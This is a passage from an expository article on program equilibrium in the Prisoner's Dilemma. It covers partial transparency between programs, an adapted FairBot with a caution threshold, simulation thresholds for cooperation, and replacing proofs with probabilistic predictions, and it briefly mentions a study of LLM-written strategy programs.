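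These results provide little evidence about cooperation in a single game, because every match had at least ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2's programs read their opponents' code most in the first set of games. Its later programs were simpler and relied on the history of play, often using versions of Tit for Tat. The instructions for the similarity experiment also suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback and recommended cooperating at first, so two programs could have cooperated for 20 rounds without recognising any similarity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the models may have learned about such strategies in training, and that the study covered only two games with two players each.

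### When players see only part of the program

Barasz and colleagues regard the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption with a "transparency map". For each program your opponent might submit, the map gives the probability your program will assign to facing each program on a fixed list. Under full transparency, your program assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program. If the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, they carry no information about which program was submitted.

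Existing programs can be adapted to act on beliefs about which opponent they face. An adapted FairBot considers each program it might be playing and looks for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew for certain that its opponent was this FairBot. FairBot then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. Suppose α is 0.6 and FairBot gives probability 0.7 to a copy of itself and 0.3 to DefectBot. It cooperates, and gets 0 if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, so this version of FairBot can be exploited, unlike the original.

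However much the players can see of each other, it is an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect, as in the ordinary game. Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium only if at least one player has no "undetectable deviations". A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might have, they could get either move from another program that looks the same to their opponent.

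If each player can always replace a cooperating program with one that defects but looks the same to the opponent, both programs defect in any equilibrium where each player submits a single program. Suppose both programs cooperate. You could switch to a lookalike that defects, and your opponent's program would still cooperate, so you would get 3 points instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same applies if your opponent can only test your program on sample inputs, because you can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on others.

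Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs, not including PrudentBot. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and FairBot's mirror image, and the other four simulate how their opponent treats other programs. Under full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended up cooperating completely. The researchers then added two spoilers, the kind of program that rules out a best agent in theory. One of them defects only against the exact code of FairBot. With both spoilers included, 97.5% of starting populations still ended up cooperating completely.

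With partial transparency, each program's belief gave more probability to programs that resembled the real opponent. In one version, programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against the same opponents. In the other, they counted as similar if their code had a similar structure. The researchers measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the lowest level at which complete cooperation was an equilibrium:

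| Caution α | Programs compared by behaviour | Programs compared by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached complete cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and their members cooperated about 20% of the time.

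The last row matters most for the intended agent. A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain, and in these simulations it could be certain only under full transparency. An agent designed never to be exploited therefore defects whenever it has any doubt about who it is playing.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches are too long to find. If those proofs fit within the limit, complete cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

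### Predictions in place of proofs

The opponent's identity is uncertain for these adapted programs, but the adapted FairBot still needs to prove what each possible opponent would do. Against a large neural network, an agent may only be able to estimate what the network will do. Barasz and colleagues list replacing proofs with probabilities as an open problem.

Two players' predictions about each other can be self-fulfilling in more than one way. Suppose each player cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to cooperate. If both expect cooperation, they both cooperate, and if both expect defection, they both defect, so their predictions are right either way. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't determine which outcome these players reach.

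Oesterheld's random exit suggests a way to choose between the two. Suppose each player cooperates unconditionally with a small probability e, and otherwise cooperates with probability q, its prediction of how likely the other is to cooperate. If the players are alike and their predictions are accurate, q must equal e + (1 − e)q. The only solution is q = 1, so both always cooperate. The drawback, as with Oesterheld's program, is that they occasionally cooperate with DefectBot.

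You need two predictions to defect against CooperateBot, just as PrudentBot needs two proofs. Let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates with you if you cooperate, and b the probability that it cooperates with DefectBot. If you use b to estimate how likely the opponent would be to cooperate if you defected, cooperating earns 2a on average and defecting earns 1 + 2b, so you should cooperate if a − b is greater than one half. For CooperateBot, both probabilities are 1, so you defect. For a matching predictor with accuracy p, a is p and b is 1 − p, so you cooperate if p is greater than 3/4, as before.

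Opponents can still exploit you if you follow this rule. Suppose an opponent cooperates with you 60% of the time and never cooperates with DefectBot. Under the rule, you cooperate. You then average 1.2 points and your opponent 2.4, and you get nothing in 40% of games. An opponent that knows your rule can lower its cooperation rate to just over 50%, so the players are back to bargaining over unequal deals, as Barasz and colleagues expected once probabilities entered the game.
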